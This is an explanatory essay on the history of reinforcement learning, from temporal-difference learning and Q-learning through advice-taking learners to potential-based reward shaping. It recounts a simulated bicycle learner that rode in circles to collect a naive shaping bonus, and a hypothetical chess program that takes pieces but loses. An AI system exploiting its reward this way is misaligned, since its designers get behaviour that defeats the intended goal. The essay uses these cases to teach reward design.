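This is the *temporal-difference error*. The critic lowers V(s) if δ is negative, which means things turned out worse than it predicted, and raises V(s) if δ is positive.

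In a simplified example, the pole falls several times in the same way, passing through states A, B and C before each failure. All values start at zero, and the critic corrects each error in full.

| Value of each state | A (three steps before failure) | B (two steps) | C (one step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one fall | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| After two falls | 0 | −0.95 | −1 |
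| After three falls | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1 |

The bad news travels back one step per fall. (The actual systems corrected only part of each error at a time, and some also kept a fading record of recent states so that one failure could correct several of them.)

Now suppose that in state C the actor tries a different push and the pole swings back to state A. The reward is 0, as usual, but the temporal-difference error is

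0 + 0.95 × (−0.90) − (−1) ≈ +0.14

The actor therefore learns at once that this push was good, even though the environment has sent it only a zero. The actor makes a push more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. The environment still sends a single number, almost always zero, and the critic uses what it has learned from earlier failures to turn that number into an evaluation at every step.

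Learning from a single number takes many failures. In Anderson's experiments, random pushing kept the pole up for about 12 steps on average. A system with one-layer networks reached about 16, partly because a single layer could not represent a value function that is high when the pole is near balance and low on either side. With two layers, the system averaged 120,000 steps per trial by the end of training, after about 8,000 failures.

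In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) developed the critic's rule into a general method of prediction. He named Samuel's checkers program as the method's earliest and best-known use. Barto was surprised that Sutton, his student, had improved on a central part of such a respected old program.

### How Watkins connected learning to dynamic programming

The pole-balancing system worked, but it was not obvious how its rules related to any established theory. Christopher Watkins, a young researcher at Philips Research Laboratories in England, made the connection. In his short history of the field, he describes himself as a thoroughly unsuccessful graduate student who had tried to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children.

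In 1987 Philips sent Watkins to a machine learning workshop in California. Bored by one of the talks, he interrupted to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning, and the speaker replied that it had all been done. Sutton liked the question, and in the coffee break he came over and gave Watkins some papers. Watkins read the one on pole-balancing over and over on the flight home, and it seemed to him "like a new small island that had risen by itself out of the ocean".

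He went looking for the missing theory in the company library, which was small and a little out of date, and found *Applied Dynamic Programming*, a 1962 book by Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. *Dynamic programming* is a way of finding the best sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end. It depends on a simple property of the return:

G = R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + … = R1 + γ(R2 + γR3 + …)

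The part in brackets is the return from the next step onwards, so anyone who knows the value of the next state can ignore everything that happens after it.

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and making the best possible choices from then on. Then

Q(s, a) = the average of [R + γ max Q(s′, b)]

where "max" means the highest value over all the actions b available in the next state s′, and the average covers whatever chance may do. This is a form of *Bellman's equation*. In the maze with ten forks and γ = 0.9, the correct turn at the last fork is worth 1. The correct turn at the fork before it is worth 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on back to the entrance.

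Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that whoever did the calculation knew the whole Markov decision process, including the probability of every outcome. Watkins asked what would happen if a small animal lived inside such a process without knowing its structure. The animal could see only its current state, its action, the reward it got and the next state. He realised that the animal could still do dynamic programming, a little at a time, by using each experience as a sample of the average in Bellman's equation.

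The simplest method he found was *Q-learning*. The learner keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action, and after each step it changes one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The part in square brackets is again a temporal-difference error. With α = 0.5 and all estimates at zero, the first time the maze robot makes the last correct turn, it receives 1 and raises its estimate for that turn to 0.5. The next time it makes the correct turn at the ninth fork, it gets no reward, but the correct turn at the next fork now has an estimate of 0.5. The robot therefore raises its estimate for the ninth turn to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

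In his 1989 thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, Watkins presents all this as an answer to the question of how an animal might learn what it ought to do. Behavioural ecologists already used dynamic programming to calculate what that was. Barto, who happened to be on sabbatical at Watkins's college in Cambridge, became his external examiner. Later that year Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1989), in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, showed how a learning rule similar to the pole-balancer's critic fitted into dynamic programming.

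The connection gave the field theorems. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, cited Watkins's result that Q-learning converges to the true values with probability one, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size suitably. (His original sketch of a proof had not quite shown this. Peter Dayan, then a student in Edinburgh, noticed, and the two of them published a corrected version in 1992.)

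The connection also led people to compare reinforcement learning with dynamic programming, not just with supervised learning. Barto accepts that reinforcement learning deserved its reputation for being slow compared with supervised learning. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon came close to the level of the strongest backgammon players after playing a little over a million games against itself. Backgammon has roughly 10^20 states, and conventional dynamic programming has to sweep through all of them repeatedly. Barto estimated that a single sweep would have taken the computers of the day more than 1,000 years.

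### What goes wrong with two numbers

Bellman's equation adds rewards together and picks the action with the highest total, and these two operations require the reward to have different properties.

Suppose a delivery robot receives two numbers after each action, one for parcels delivered and one for collisions. It can learn to predict both. Addition works on pairs as well as on single numbers, so the robot could run a separate critic for each, and for a fixed policy both would be perfectly good value functions. The trouble starts when it has to choose. Say its estimates at a junction are:

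| Turn | Expected deliveries | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 3 |
| Right | 7 | 1 |

Neither turn is better on both counts, so "max" has no meaning here. The update for the previous junction needs that maximum, so that update can't be calculated either.

The robot could keep both options and pass them back. But if each of ten forks offers a trade-off like this, there may be 1,024 routes, none better than another on both measures, and the robot would have to remember them all.

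Somebody could instead decide how many deliveries a collision cancels out. If each collision cancels out one, left scores 7 and right scores 6. If each cancels out two, left scores 4 and right scores 5. The robot can now choose because the two numbers have been combined into one, but a person has to set the weight by judging what matters. Sutton and colleagues gave the example of a walking robot, whose designer may not know how its limbs should move but can ask it to go forward, keep its balance and avoid damage. A Q-learning robot needs a single reward that trades off those three aims.

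A complete ordering of the options is enough to choose between them, and it does not have to come from one number. A designer could rank safety first and use deliveries only to break ties. But learned estimates of safety are hardly ever exactly equal, so the deliveries would almost never count.

An ordering alone is also not enough for the sum. A teacher may grade outcomes "good", "fair" and "poor" without having any view on whether one good and one poor outcome are better than two fair ones. The recursion needs grades that add up, and averaging over chance needs differences between them that mean something. (Economists' utility axioms state conditions under which preferences between gambles can take this form.)

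### Dopamine

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from neurons in monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's handling of reward. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received an unexpected reward, such as juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal such as a light came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst after the light and no longer did so after the juice.

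This looks like a temporal-difference error. Suppose there is no discounting and the juice is worth 1. Before learning, the juice arrives unpredicted, and δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, when the light comes on, it raises the predicted reward from 0 to 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice follows, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the neurons do fire less than usual when it was due. Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague made the comparison in a well-known 1997 paper in *Science*. Montague and Sejnowski (1994) had already suggested that a predictive learning rule could act through chemical systems that spread signals widely through the brain.

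Barto points out that these data did not exist when he and Sutton worked on the algorithm, so it was not fitted to them. The match is impressive, but it is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because Sutton had drawn on experiments in animal conditioning and the rule already reflected a good deal about how animals learn. In 2019 Barto said it was almost universally accepted that bursts of dopamine activity carry errors in predicting reward. He was more careful about Klopf's claim that each neuron is a hedonist, which these findings do not directly support.

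Later work has complicated the simplest reading, which is that dopamine neurons all broadcast the same error and so would give the brain a scalar teaching signal much like the critic's. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how large a reward must be before they respond to it as better than expected. Together, such neurons could represent a range of possible rewards, not just the average. In 2025 Paul Masset and colleagues found that individual dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards.

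Those neurons' signals still concern reward. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that departs further from the original theory. In mice learning to respond to sounds, dopamine in one brain region, the tail of the striatum, tracked how much an action differed from what the mouse usually did in that situation, regardless of the action's value. The researchers argued that this signal helps to form habits. A 2024 model by Rachel Lee and colleagues stays closer to the original theory. In it, each neuron calculates a prediction error from only some features of the situation, so the neurons' signals differ.

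This weakens the argument that learning must use a single number because learning in the brain does, but it doesn't rule out a single reward. A learner can have many internal error signals and still pursue one quantity, as in Lee's model.

### The definition and the reasons for it

In 1992, five years before the dopamine paper, Sutton edited a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. In its introduction, he defined reinforcement learning as learning "a mapping from situations to actions so as to maximize a scalar reward". He added that the learner is not told which action to take and has to discover which actions yield the most reward by trying them.

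Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, has nearly the same definition, with "numerical reward signal" in place of "scalar reward". It defines the field by this problem rather than by a set of methods. Sutton and Barto wrote in the preface that they had rescued the idea of "a learning system that wants something" and adapts its behaviour to maximise a special signal. Sutton's reward hypothesis came later, in 2004.

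At least four things favoured a single number, and the evidence that they influenced the choice is uneven.

The number's origin in psychology is well documented. Sutton and Barto credited Klopf in the preface to their textbook and dedicated the second edition to his memory, and Barto (1995) traced the adaptive critic back to his ideas. Klopf's ideas in turn drew on Thorndike's scale of satisfaction and discomfort. But this history explains where the number came from better than why it lasted, since Barto and Sutton dropped other parts of Klopf's theory when those parts got in the way.

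Mathematical convenience is a documented reason for using a single number in 1981, when researchers set aside problems with several measures. It probably mattered more after 1989, although this is an inference. Bellman's framework already had a scalar reward, so anyone who wanted to use its theorems adopted that reward too.

They also cared that a teacher needs to know little to provide a single number. In the 1981 report, they objected that the perceptron, an early neural network, needed an environment that could supply a specific kind of detailed information. Anderson made the same point about the pole, saying that supervised learning could not train the actor because nobody had given it the correct pushes. This is a good reason to build learners that can manage on a reward alone, but it does not justify withholding other information when a teacher happens to know more.

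The remaining motive is the wish to keep reinforcement learning distinct from supervised learning, which Barto and Sutton certainly had. They had spent years explaining that other researchers confused the two, and Sutton put the distinction into the definition itself. The evidence doesn't establish that they left advice out to keep that distinction clear, and one passage in their textbook counts against a strong version of the claim. Sutton and Barto warn there that designers should use the reward to tell a robot what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, or it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. In a footnote they add that there are better places for knowledge about how to do a task, such as the initial policy or value function.

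## Teachers who suggest actions and rules, 1991 to 2005

By the time Sutton and Barto's textbook appeared in 1998, several researchers had spent years putting knowledge about how to do a task into policies and value functions, often with a teacher who stepped in while the program was learning. The reward still defined the goal, and the learner used it to check whether the teacher's help was useful, but it no longer had to work everything out from that one number.

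Researchers who added advice mainly wanted faster learning. Anderson's simulated pole fell about 8,000 times before the program could balance it well, and few real robots would survive that many failures.

### Driving a robot through a door

In 1991, Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, began publishing work on teaching simulated robots by steering them to their goals. As Lin steered, the program stored each situation, action, reward and next situation. *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (Lin, 1993) calls the record of one such drive a *taught lesson*. The program fed the lesson to its Q-learning rule many times, just as it did with records of its own attempts. Lin called this reuse of records *experience replay*.

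In the maze with ten forks, a Q-learning robot on its own needs 1,024 attempts on average to get out for the first time. Until then every reward is zero, so all its estimates stay at zero and it can only choose turns at random. A taught lesson contains all ten correct turns and the reward at the end. Lin replayed lessons backwards so that credit for the reward could reach every turn in one pass. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1, one pass gives all ten turns their correct values, from 1 for the last down to about 0.39 for the first. The wrong turns still have a value of 0, so a robot that picks the higher value at each fork follows the correct route out. Replaying the lesson forwards would take ten passes to produce the same values.

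Lin had three objections to having a program copy the ten turns, though it would get out that way too. The teacher has to provide examples of most of the situations the robot will meet, somebody has to be on hand when a new situation comes up, and a robot that copies a mediocre teacher will be mediocre. Lin's robot used the lesson to estimate how good the teacher's actions were, so it could learn from a failed demonstration and later improve on a clumsy one. This matters because the best action for a person who can see the whole room may not be the best for a robot that has only sonar.

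How much the lessons helped depended on the task. In one of Lin's simulations, a creature collected food on a grid while four enemies chased it. Plain Q-learning took 200 games to reach an average of eight pieces of food. Adding replay cut this to 80 games, and also adding two taught lessons cut it to 60. Most of the improvement came from replay in this world, where food was easy to find by accident.

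Getting through a doorway by accident is much harder. Lin's simulated robot received a reward of 100 for passing through a door, −10 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Without a teacher, it took 280 trials to reach an average reward of 2.5 per step. With three taught lessons it took 20 trials, and with ten lessons, 10. In one of the seven runs without a teacher, the robot never learned to earn the reward for passing through the door, even when it started right in front of it.

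Docking with a battery charger posed a different problem, because the robot had to drive into the charger after learning early in training that driving into things was bad. In two of seven runs without lessons, it kept avoiding the charger and never learned to dock. The reward function described the task correctly, since a successful dock gave a reward of 100 and a collision a penalty of only 10. But the robot hadn't experienced a successful dock, and a lesson could show it one. Lessons helped much less with following a wall, where the robot received a reward at almost every step.

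Lin also tried to make the program learn more from each lesson. Replaying an action gives the program information only about that action's value. But if the teacher's action is the best one available, every other action should have a lower value. Lin had the program check for this and, when another action's value was too high, either raise the value of the taught action or lower the value of the other. Both corrections tended to help when the robot had three lessons, but made little difference with ten. Lin's explanation was that some demonstrations were not optimal, so the program sometimes wrongly treated the taught action as the best.

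### Telling the learner what to do next

Lin's teacher had to perform the task from start to finish. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Jeffery Clouse and Paul Utgoff described a less demanding method, in which a person watches the learner practise and can step in to tell it which action to take at that moment.

Once the learner has obeyed, it still has to decide how far to change its policy. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, a technical report from the University of Massachusetts, compared two answers. Suppose a program is steering a ship. The actor would choose a heading of 10 degrees and the supervisor suggests 40, a gap of 30. Leaving out exploration and the sharing of control, the two rules are:

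- Direct: change in the actor's heading = α × (supervisor's heading − actor's heading)
- Indirect: change in the actor's heading = α × δ × (supervisor's heading − actor's heading)

Here α is a step size and δ is the critic's temporal-difference error after the ship has followed the suggestion. With α = 0.1, the direct rule moves the actor's choice 3 degrees towards the supervisor's, whatever the value of δ. The indirect rule moves it 3 degrees towards the supervisor's if δ is 1, and 3 degrees away if δ is −1. If δ is 0, the choice doesn't change.

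Rosenstein and Barto traced the indirect approach to Clouse and Utgoff, and to separate work by Benbrahim and Franklin on a walking robot. The approach makes sense for someone who trusts the critic more than the supervisor. But the critic's predictions are poor early in training, when the learner most needs help, and a wrong prediction can push the actor away from a good suggestion.

Rosenstein and Barto used the direct rule. Their supervisor for the ship was a simple controller that always pointed the ship at the goal without accounting for the current. It took 1,111 seconds to get there, compared with about 537 for the fastest possible route. The program let the supervisor steer at first and gradually took over in waters it had already visited. It reached the goal on its first trial, improved rapidly over the next hundred and then moved slowly towards the optimum, ending up much better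 than its supervisor. Rosenstein and Barto acknowledged that the direct rule has its own weakness, because further input from a supervisor can quickly undo what the learner has learned from reward.

### Turning a rule into part of a network

A teacher who can only supply actions has to repeat the same correction each time a similar situation comes up. Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin wanted the teacher to be able to state a rule once. Their 1994 paper, *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, describes a Q-learner that accepted rules at any point in its training. An observer watched it play and occasionally typed a suggestion in a simple programming language.

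The learner acted in a world resembling a video game, with enemies, obstacles and rewards to collect. It could move or push in any of four directions, or do nothing. A neural network estimated the value of each of these nine actions. Its inputs recorded how much of each sector around the learner each kind of object filled.

A lecture by Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, reproduces two sample pieces of advice. In English, the first is to move east and then north if an enemy is near and to the west and an obstacle is near and to the north. The second contains a loop. If the learner is surrounded, an enemy is near, and pushing east is safe, the learner should keep pushing and moving east until it can't push any further or is no longer surrounded.

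The program turns the first rule into network parts as follows:

1. It translates terms such as "near" and "west" into tests on the network's inputs.
2. It adds a new hidden unit that switches on when both conditions hold, meaning the enemy to the west and the obstacle to the north.
3. It links this unit to the output for "move east", which raises the estimated value of that action.
4. It adds another unit for the second half of the plan. This one switches on if the first unit was on at the previous step and the learner has just moved east. It raises the value of "move north".

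A sum can represent the word "and", as an example with made-up weights shows. Suppose each condition adds 4 to the new unit's total when it is true, and the unit subtracts a threshold of 6. When both conditions are true, the total is 2, which the usual S-shaped function turns into an output of about 0.88. When only one is true, the total is −2 and the output is about 0.12. If the link to "move east" has a weight of 2, the rule adds about 1.76 to the value of moving east when both conditions are true, but only about 0.24 when one is.

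The basic technique came from Towell and Shavlik's earlier work at Wisconsin, *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994). They used a set of roughly correct rules to lay out a network and set its starting weights, then trained it on examples. Maclin and Shavlik added rules to a network that was already learning, and extended the technique to plans and loops.

After the program has added the new units, Q-learning treats them like the rest of the network. Suppose the network now values moving east at 2.5, but after the move 1.5 turns out to be a better estimate. The error is −1, so the program reduces the weights that produced the high estimate, including the link from the advice. If this keeps happening, the advice stops having any effect. If the rule fails only when there is another enemy to the east, the network can make a smaller repair by developing a negative link from that input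 to the advice unit, which gives the rule an exception that the teacher never mentioned. Evaluating advice was the last of the five stages that Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow had described, and FOO, the Hearts program, had no such way to do it.

Maclin and Shavlik first tested whether good advice helped. They trained the learner for 1,000 games, gave it one of four sets of advice and trained it for another 2,000. The comparison learner played all 3,000 games without advice. Nandivada gives these averages:

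| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions before the game ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four sets of advice raised the total reward, by between 30 and 52 per cent, and the gains were statistically significant at the 99 per cent level. The learner appears to have used what it was told, since advice on eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number captured, and advice on being surrounded produced the longest games.

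In a second experiment, they gave the advice at the start, after 1,000 games or after 2,000. The learner reached about the same level each time, so an observer could wait to see what the learner was doing wrong before giving advice. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, also found that a learner that had already received advice could benefit from more, and that the network method did better than a naive way of using the same suggestions.

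These results are about helpful advice, and there is less evidence on harmful advice. Nandivada describes Q-learning as a way to "wash out" a poor suggestion, which is plausible given the mechanism. Maclin's 1995 thesis tested a version of the system called RATLE on two simulated tasks. According to the abstract published by the University of Wisconsin Machine Learning Research Group, the learner that refined its instructions beat both one that received instructions but did not refine them and one that received none. Learning from reward therefore improved on what the teacher had said. But the learner has to act on a bad rule to find out that it is bad, and this comparison does not measure how much a really bad rule hurts performance before it disappears.

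The National Science Foundation supported the project with $276,300 between 1996 and 2002. According to the award description, the project aimed to widen the narrow "information pipeline" between people and machine learners, a narrowness Turing had complained about in 1950. The observer did not have to understand the learner's internal workings, and the advice did not have to be completely correct.

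### Two seconds for holding the ball

Shavlik later worked with Gregory Kuhlmann, Peter Stone and Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas on a simpler way to add advice. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), they tested it on *keepaway*, a part of simulated robot soccer. Three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers inside a square 20 metres on each side. The game ends when the takers get the ball or the ball leaves the square.

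The keeper with the ball chooses between holding it and passing to one of two teammates. The keepers receive a constant reward for every time step the game lasts, so an action's value is in effect how long they can expect to keep the ball. The program estimates these values from 13 distances and angles. It learns with Sarsa, a rule closely related to Q-learning that uses the value of the next action actually chosen instead of the highest value available.

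A separate *advice unit* stores the advice throughout training. Whenever a rule's conditions hold, the unit adds 2.0 to the program's learned estimate for an action the rule recommends, or subtracts 2.0 for an action it warns against. The keeper normally chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose that a keeper has learned values of 9.0 for holding and 10.5 for passing, measured in seconds. Without advice, it passes. A rule that recommends holding adds 2.0 to the value of holding, for a total of 11.0, so the keeper holds. If games then last another 12 seconds, the program raises the learned value of holding, and the keeper goes on holding.

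But if the advice is wrong and games last only 9 seconds after a hold, the total of 11.0 was 2.0 too high. The program can't change the advice unit, so it corrects its own estimate. With a step size of one quarter, the learned value falls from 9.0 to 8.5, and the total falls to 10.5, equal to the value of passing. After a second 9-second result, the learned value is about 8.1 and the total about 10.1, so the keeper goes back to passing. If it still tries holding now and then, the learned value will approach 7.0, which offsets the bonus exactly. The advice also changes the keeper's choice only when the two values are fairly close. If passing had been worth 12 seconds, the keeper would have passed anyway.

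The four pieces of advice were first thoughts the researchers had while watching the players train. They gave each piece to the keepers in five training runs and compared the results with five runs without advice.

| Advice | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres | Consistently better play, but no faster learning |
| Quadrant | Pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the field if no opponent is there | Better play, but no faster learning |
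| Lane | Pass to a teammate if no opponent is in the triangle between you | A smaller improvement |
| Edge | Don't pass along the 5-metre strip at the edge of the field | No consistent benefit; one run seemed to profit |

Kuhlmann and colleagues were surprised that the Hold advice did not speed up learning. One would expect the opposite, a faster start and the same final level, because a learner with enough experience should discover good advice for itself.

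A plausible explanation for the Quadrant result is that the advice unit could see the full state of the game, while the learner's 13 measurements did not include which quarter of the field a player was in, so the rule gave the keepers a distinction they could not have learned. This doesn't explain the Hold result, because one of the 13 measurements was the distance to the nearest taker. Perhaps keepers without advice passed too much early on, built their other estimates around that habit and never fully lost it, much as Lin's robot kept avoiding the charger. The experiment did not test this, and five runs are too few to settle finer points.

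Combining pieces of advice gave worse results than using one at a time, though usually still better than using none. Kuhlmann and colleagues suggested that the pieces may have cancelled each other out. If one rule adds 2.0 to holding and another adds 2.0 to passing, the totals in the example become 11.0 and 12.5, and passing still leads by 1.5, as it did before any advice. Such cancellation is a serious limitation, because a teacher who gives a lot of advice will eventually give some that conflicts.

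### English as a separate problem

Despite the paper's title, nobody coached these keepers in English. The researchers wrote the advice in CLANG, a formal language that teams used in a competition for robot soccer coaches. A separate program translated English into CLANG, and the paper reports on it separately. The translator replaced one phrase at a time. Given "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", it went through these steps:

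1. "Player 2 has the ball" becomes the condition `(bowner our {2})`.
2. "Pass to player 10" becomes the action `(pass {10})`.
3. "Player 2 should" and the action become the directive `(do our {2} (pass {10}))`.
4. "If" joins the condition and the directive into a complete rule.

A program learned replacement rules of this kind from 500 CLANG statements and English versions that the researchers had written. It trained on 90 per cent of the pairs and translated the sentences in the other 10 per cent, with a different 10 per cent held out each time. About a third of the translations were completely correct, and most of the others were mostly correct.

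A mostly correct CLANG statement can still be far from useful, because only the choice of `do` or `dont` separates telling a player to pass from telling them not to. The test was also easier than real coaching in one respect, because the English sentences began as CLANG statements. A person coaching from the touchline would say many things that CLANG cannot express.

### Advice as a soft constraint

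In 2005 Maclin, Shavlik and their colleagues dropped the added network units and turned to optimisation. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006), in *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method. The value of each action is a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as the distance to the goal. After every batch of 25 games, the program looks for the weights that minimise

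model size + C × data misfit + μ × advice misfit

Model size is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so minimizing it favors simple models. Data misfit measures how far the estimated values are from those suggested by the games played. Advice misfit measures how far they are from satisfying the advice. C and μ set the importance of each kind of misfit. The advice is therefore a *soft constraint*, which the program may violate, but doing so increases the total it minimizes.

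The advice takes the form of a preference, such as that shooting is better than moving ahead when the goal is at most 10 units away. The value of shooting must then exceed the value of moving ahead by at least a small margin β in every situation that meets the condition. The program can check this without visiting all those situations. If distance were the only feature, the gap between the two values would change linearly with distance, so a gap of at least β at both 0 and 10 would be at least β everywhere in between.

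Suppose C is 1 and the program is choosing between two models, each of size 4. The first does not use the advice and fits the games well, with a data misfit of 1 and an advice misfit of 0.3. The second matches the advice completely but has a data misfit of 3.

| Importance of advice (μ) | Cost of ignoring the advice | Cost of obeying it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 | 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 | Obey |
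| 5 | 4 + 1 + 1.5 = 6.5 | 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 | Ignore |

Torrey and colleagues halved the importance of advice every 1,000 games, so the program could move from the first row to the second as its experience grew. It could also choose a model between the two that followed the advice approximately.

This fixed one awkward feature of the keepaway system. A coach knows that shooting is better than dribbling from close range, but has no reason to know that it is better by 2.0. Torrey and colleagues pointed out that their teacher only had to state a preference, without thinking about the learner's internal values. Somebody still had to choose μ and how quickly it faded, which amounts to deciding in advance how long to trust the teacher.

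### Why advice-taking stayed a small field

Rosenstein and Barto wrote in 2002 that the general problem of combining a teacher with reinforcement learning had become "quite popular", but that combining supervised learning with actor-critic learning had received "almost no attention" since Clouse and Utgoff suggested it. Researchers were trying demonstrations, hand-designed controllers and extra rewards, including potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The field lacked a common method that other researchers adopted and improved.

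One likely reason is the work needed to build the vocabulary. Before anyone could tell the Wisconsin learner what to do about a nearby enemy, a programmer had to define "near", and a different game would need different terms. *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, a 2020 survey, found that most systems still relied on an internal representation of advice that the designer had fixed beforehand.

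These languages also left the hardest part of advice-taking to the teacher. FOO had converted "avoid taking points" into playing a low card. A teacher using CLANG or the Wisconsin language had to do that conversion and enter a rule that named a condition and an action. Someone who can do this can often build the knowledge into the program directly. Kuhlmann and colleagues had already built much of what they knew about soccer into their keepers, which started with ready-made skills for holding and passing and with 13 well-chosen measurements. The advice could only add to that design.

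Natural language would have removed some of this burden, but the translator got only a third of sentences completely right, so it was not ready for ordinary users. If its errors were independent, it would translate four rules without a mistake about once in 81 attempts.

Advice methods probably did not catch on because every new task required a new set of definitions, whereas a reward could be written in a line or two and the same learning algorithm would run on it unchanged. Small gains are a weaker explanation. The keepaway results were modest and one of the four rules barely helped, but in other small simulated worlds, Lin's three lessons cut the number of trials by a factor of 14, and Maclin and Shavlik's advice raised reward by up to half.

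The Wisconsin group moved partly away from human teachers. Torrey and colleagues used soft constraints mainly for *transfer*, in which a program extracts advice from one game it has learned and applies it to another. A learner that had played keepaway could share what it knew about passing with one that was learning to score goals, and a person could add some hints. Maclin's papers, listed on the University of Minnesota Duluth's *Recent Publications* page, show the work continuing until 2011, increasingly on classifiers instead of agents that act. Sixteen years after Clouse and Utgoff's paper, *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning* (Torrey, Walker and colleagues, 2008) still described reinforcement learning agents as "not typically able to take advice".

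## Advice converted into extra reward, 1994 to 2003

Other researchers kept the learning algorithm unchanged and put the teacher's knowledge into the reward, instead of building a rule language for each new task. They gave the learner small rewards along the way, in addition to the reward for finishing the task.

Psychologists call this *shaping*. B. F. Skinner taught a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. If he had rewarded only the push itself, the rat might have taken a very long time to find the lever.

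### Robots and a bicycle

Maja Mataric applied the idea to mobile robots learning to forage, which meant finding small objects and carrying them home. *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (Mataric, 1994) treated shaping as the design of a richer reward function. Her robots had *progress estimators*, which gave a positive or negative signal according to whether a robot was getting closer to its current goal. Frequent signals made a robot less likely to get credit for useless behaviour that happened to come just before a success. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used a method they called *robot shaping*, which translated a trainer's instructions into rewards while a small robot carried out its task.

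The best-known failure came four years later, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). A program had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal at the same time, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards the goal, but no penalty for driving away from it. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected rewards whenever it approached the goal and was not penalised when it turned away. A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes them saying that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

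The obvious fix is to penalize moving away from the goal, as Mataric's progress estimators did. But the learner can still gain reward by circling if the penalty is too small, and it may not take a necessary detour if the penalty is too large.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell answered this with a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. Whenever the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus

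F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's discount factor. Any policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and the reverse holds too.

To see why, follow a learner through states s0, s1, s2 and so on, and add up its discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The +γΦ(s1) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s1) from the second. The terms in Φ(s2) cancel in the same way, as do the later ones, so after T steps only γ^TΦ(sT) − Φ(s0) is left. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task does end, the designer removes that term by setting the potential of every final state to zero. The bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(s0) whatever the learner does. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

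In a small version of the bicycle problem, with γ = 0.9, the rider starts at A and can go to B and then to C. From C, the rider can go to the goal, for a reward of 10, or back to A. The naive bonus is 3 for every move towards the goal. The potentials are 3 at A, 6 at B, 9 at C and 0 at the goal.

| Move | Task reward | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 3 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 |
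| B to C | 0 | 3 | 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 |
| C to goal | 10 | 3 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 9 = −6.3 |

| Return from A | Task reward only | With naive bonus | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride straight to the goal | 8.1 | 16.2 | 5.1 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 21.0 | −3.0 |

With the naive bonus, circling earns a higher return than going straight to the goal. The potential-based bonus lowers both returns by 3, the potential of A, so going straight to the goal earns 8.1 more than circling, as it did before any bonus was added.

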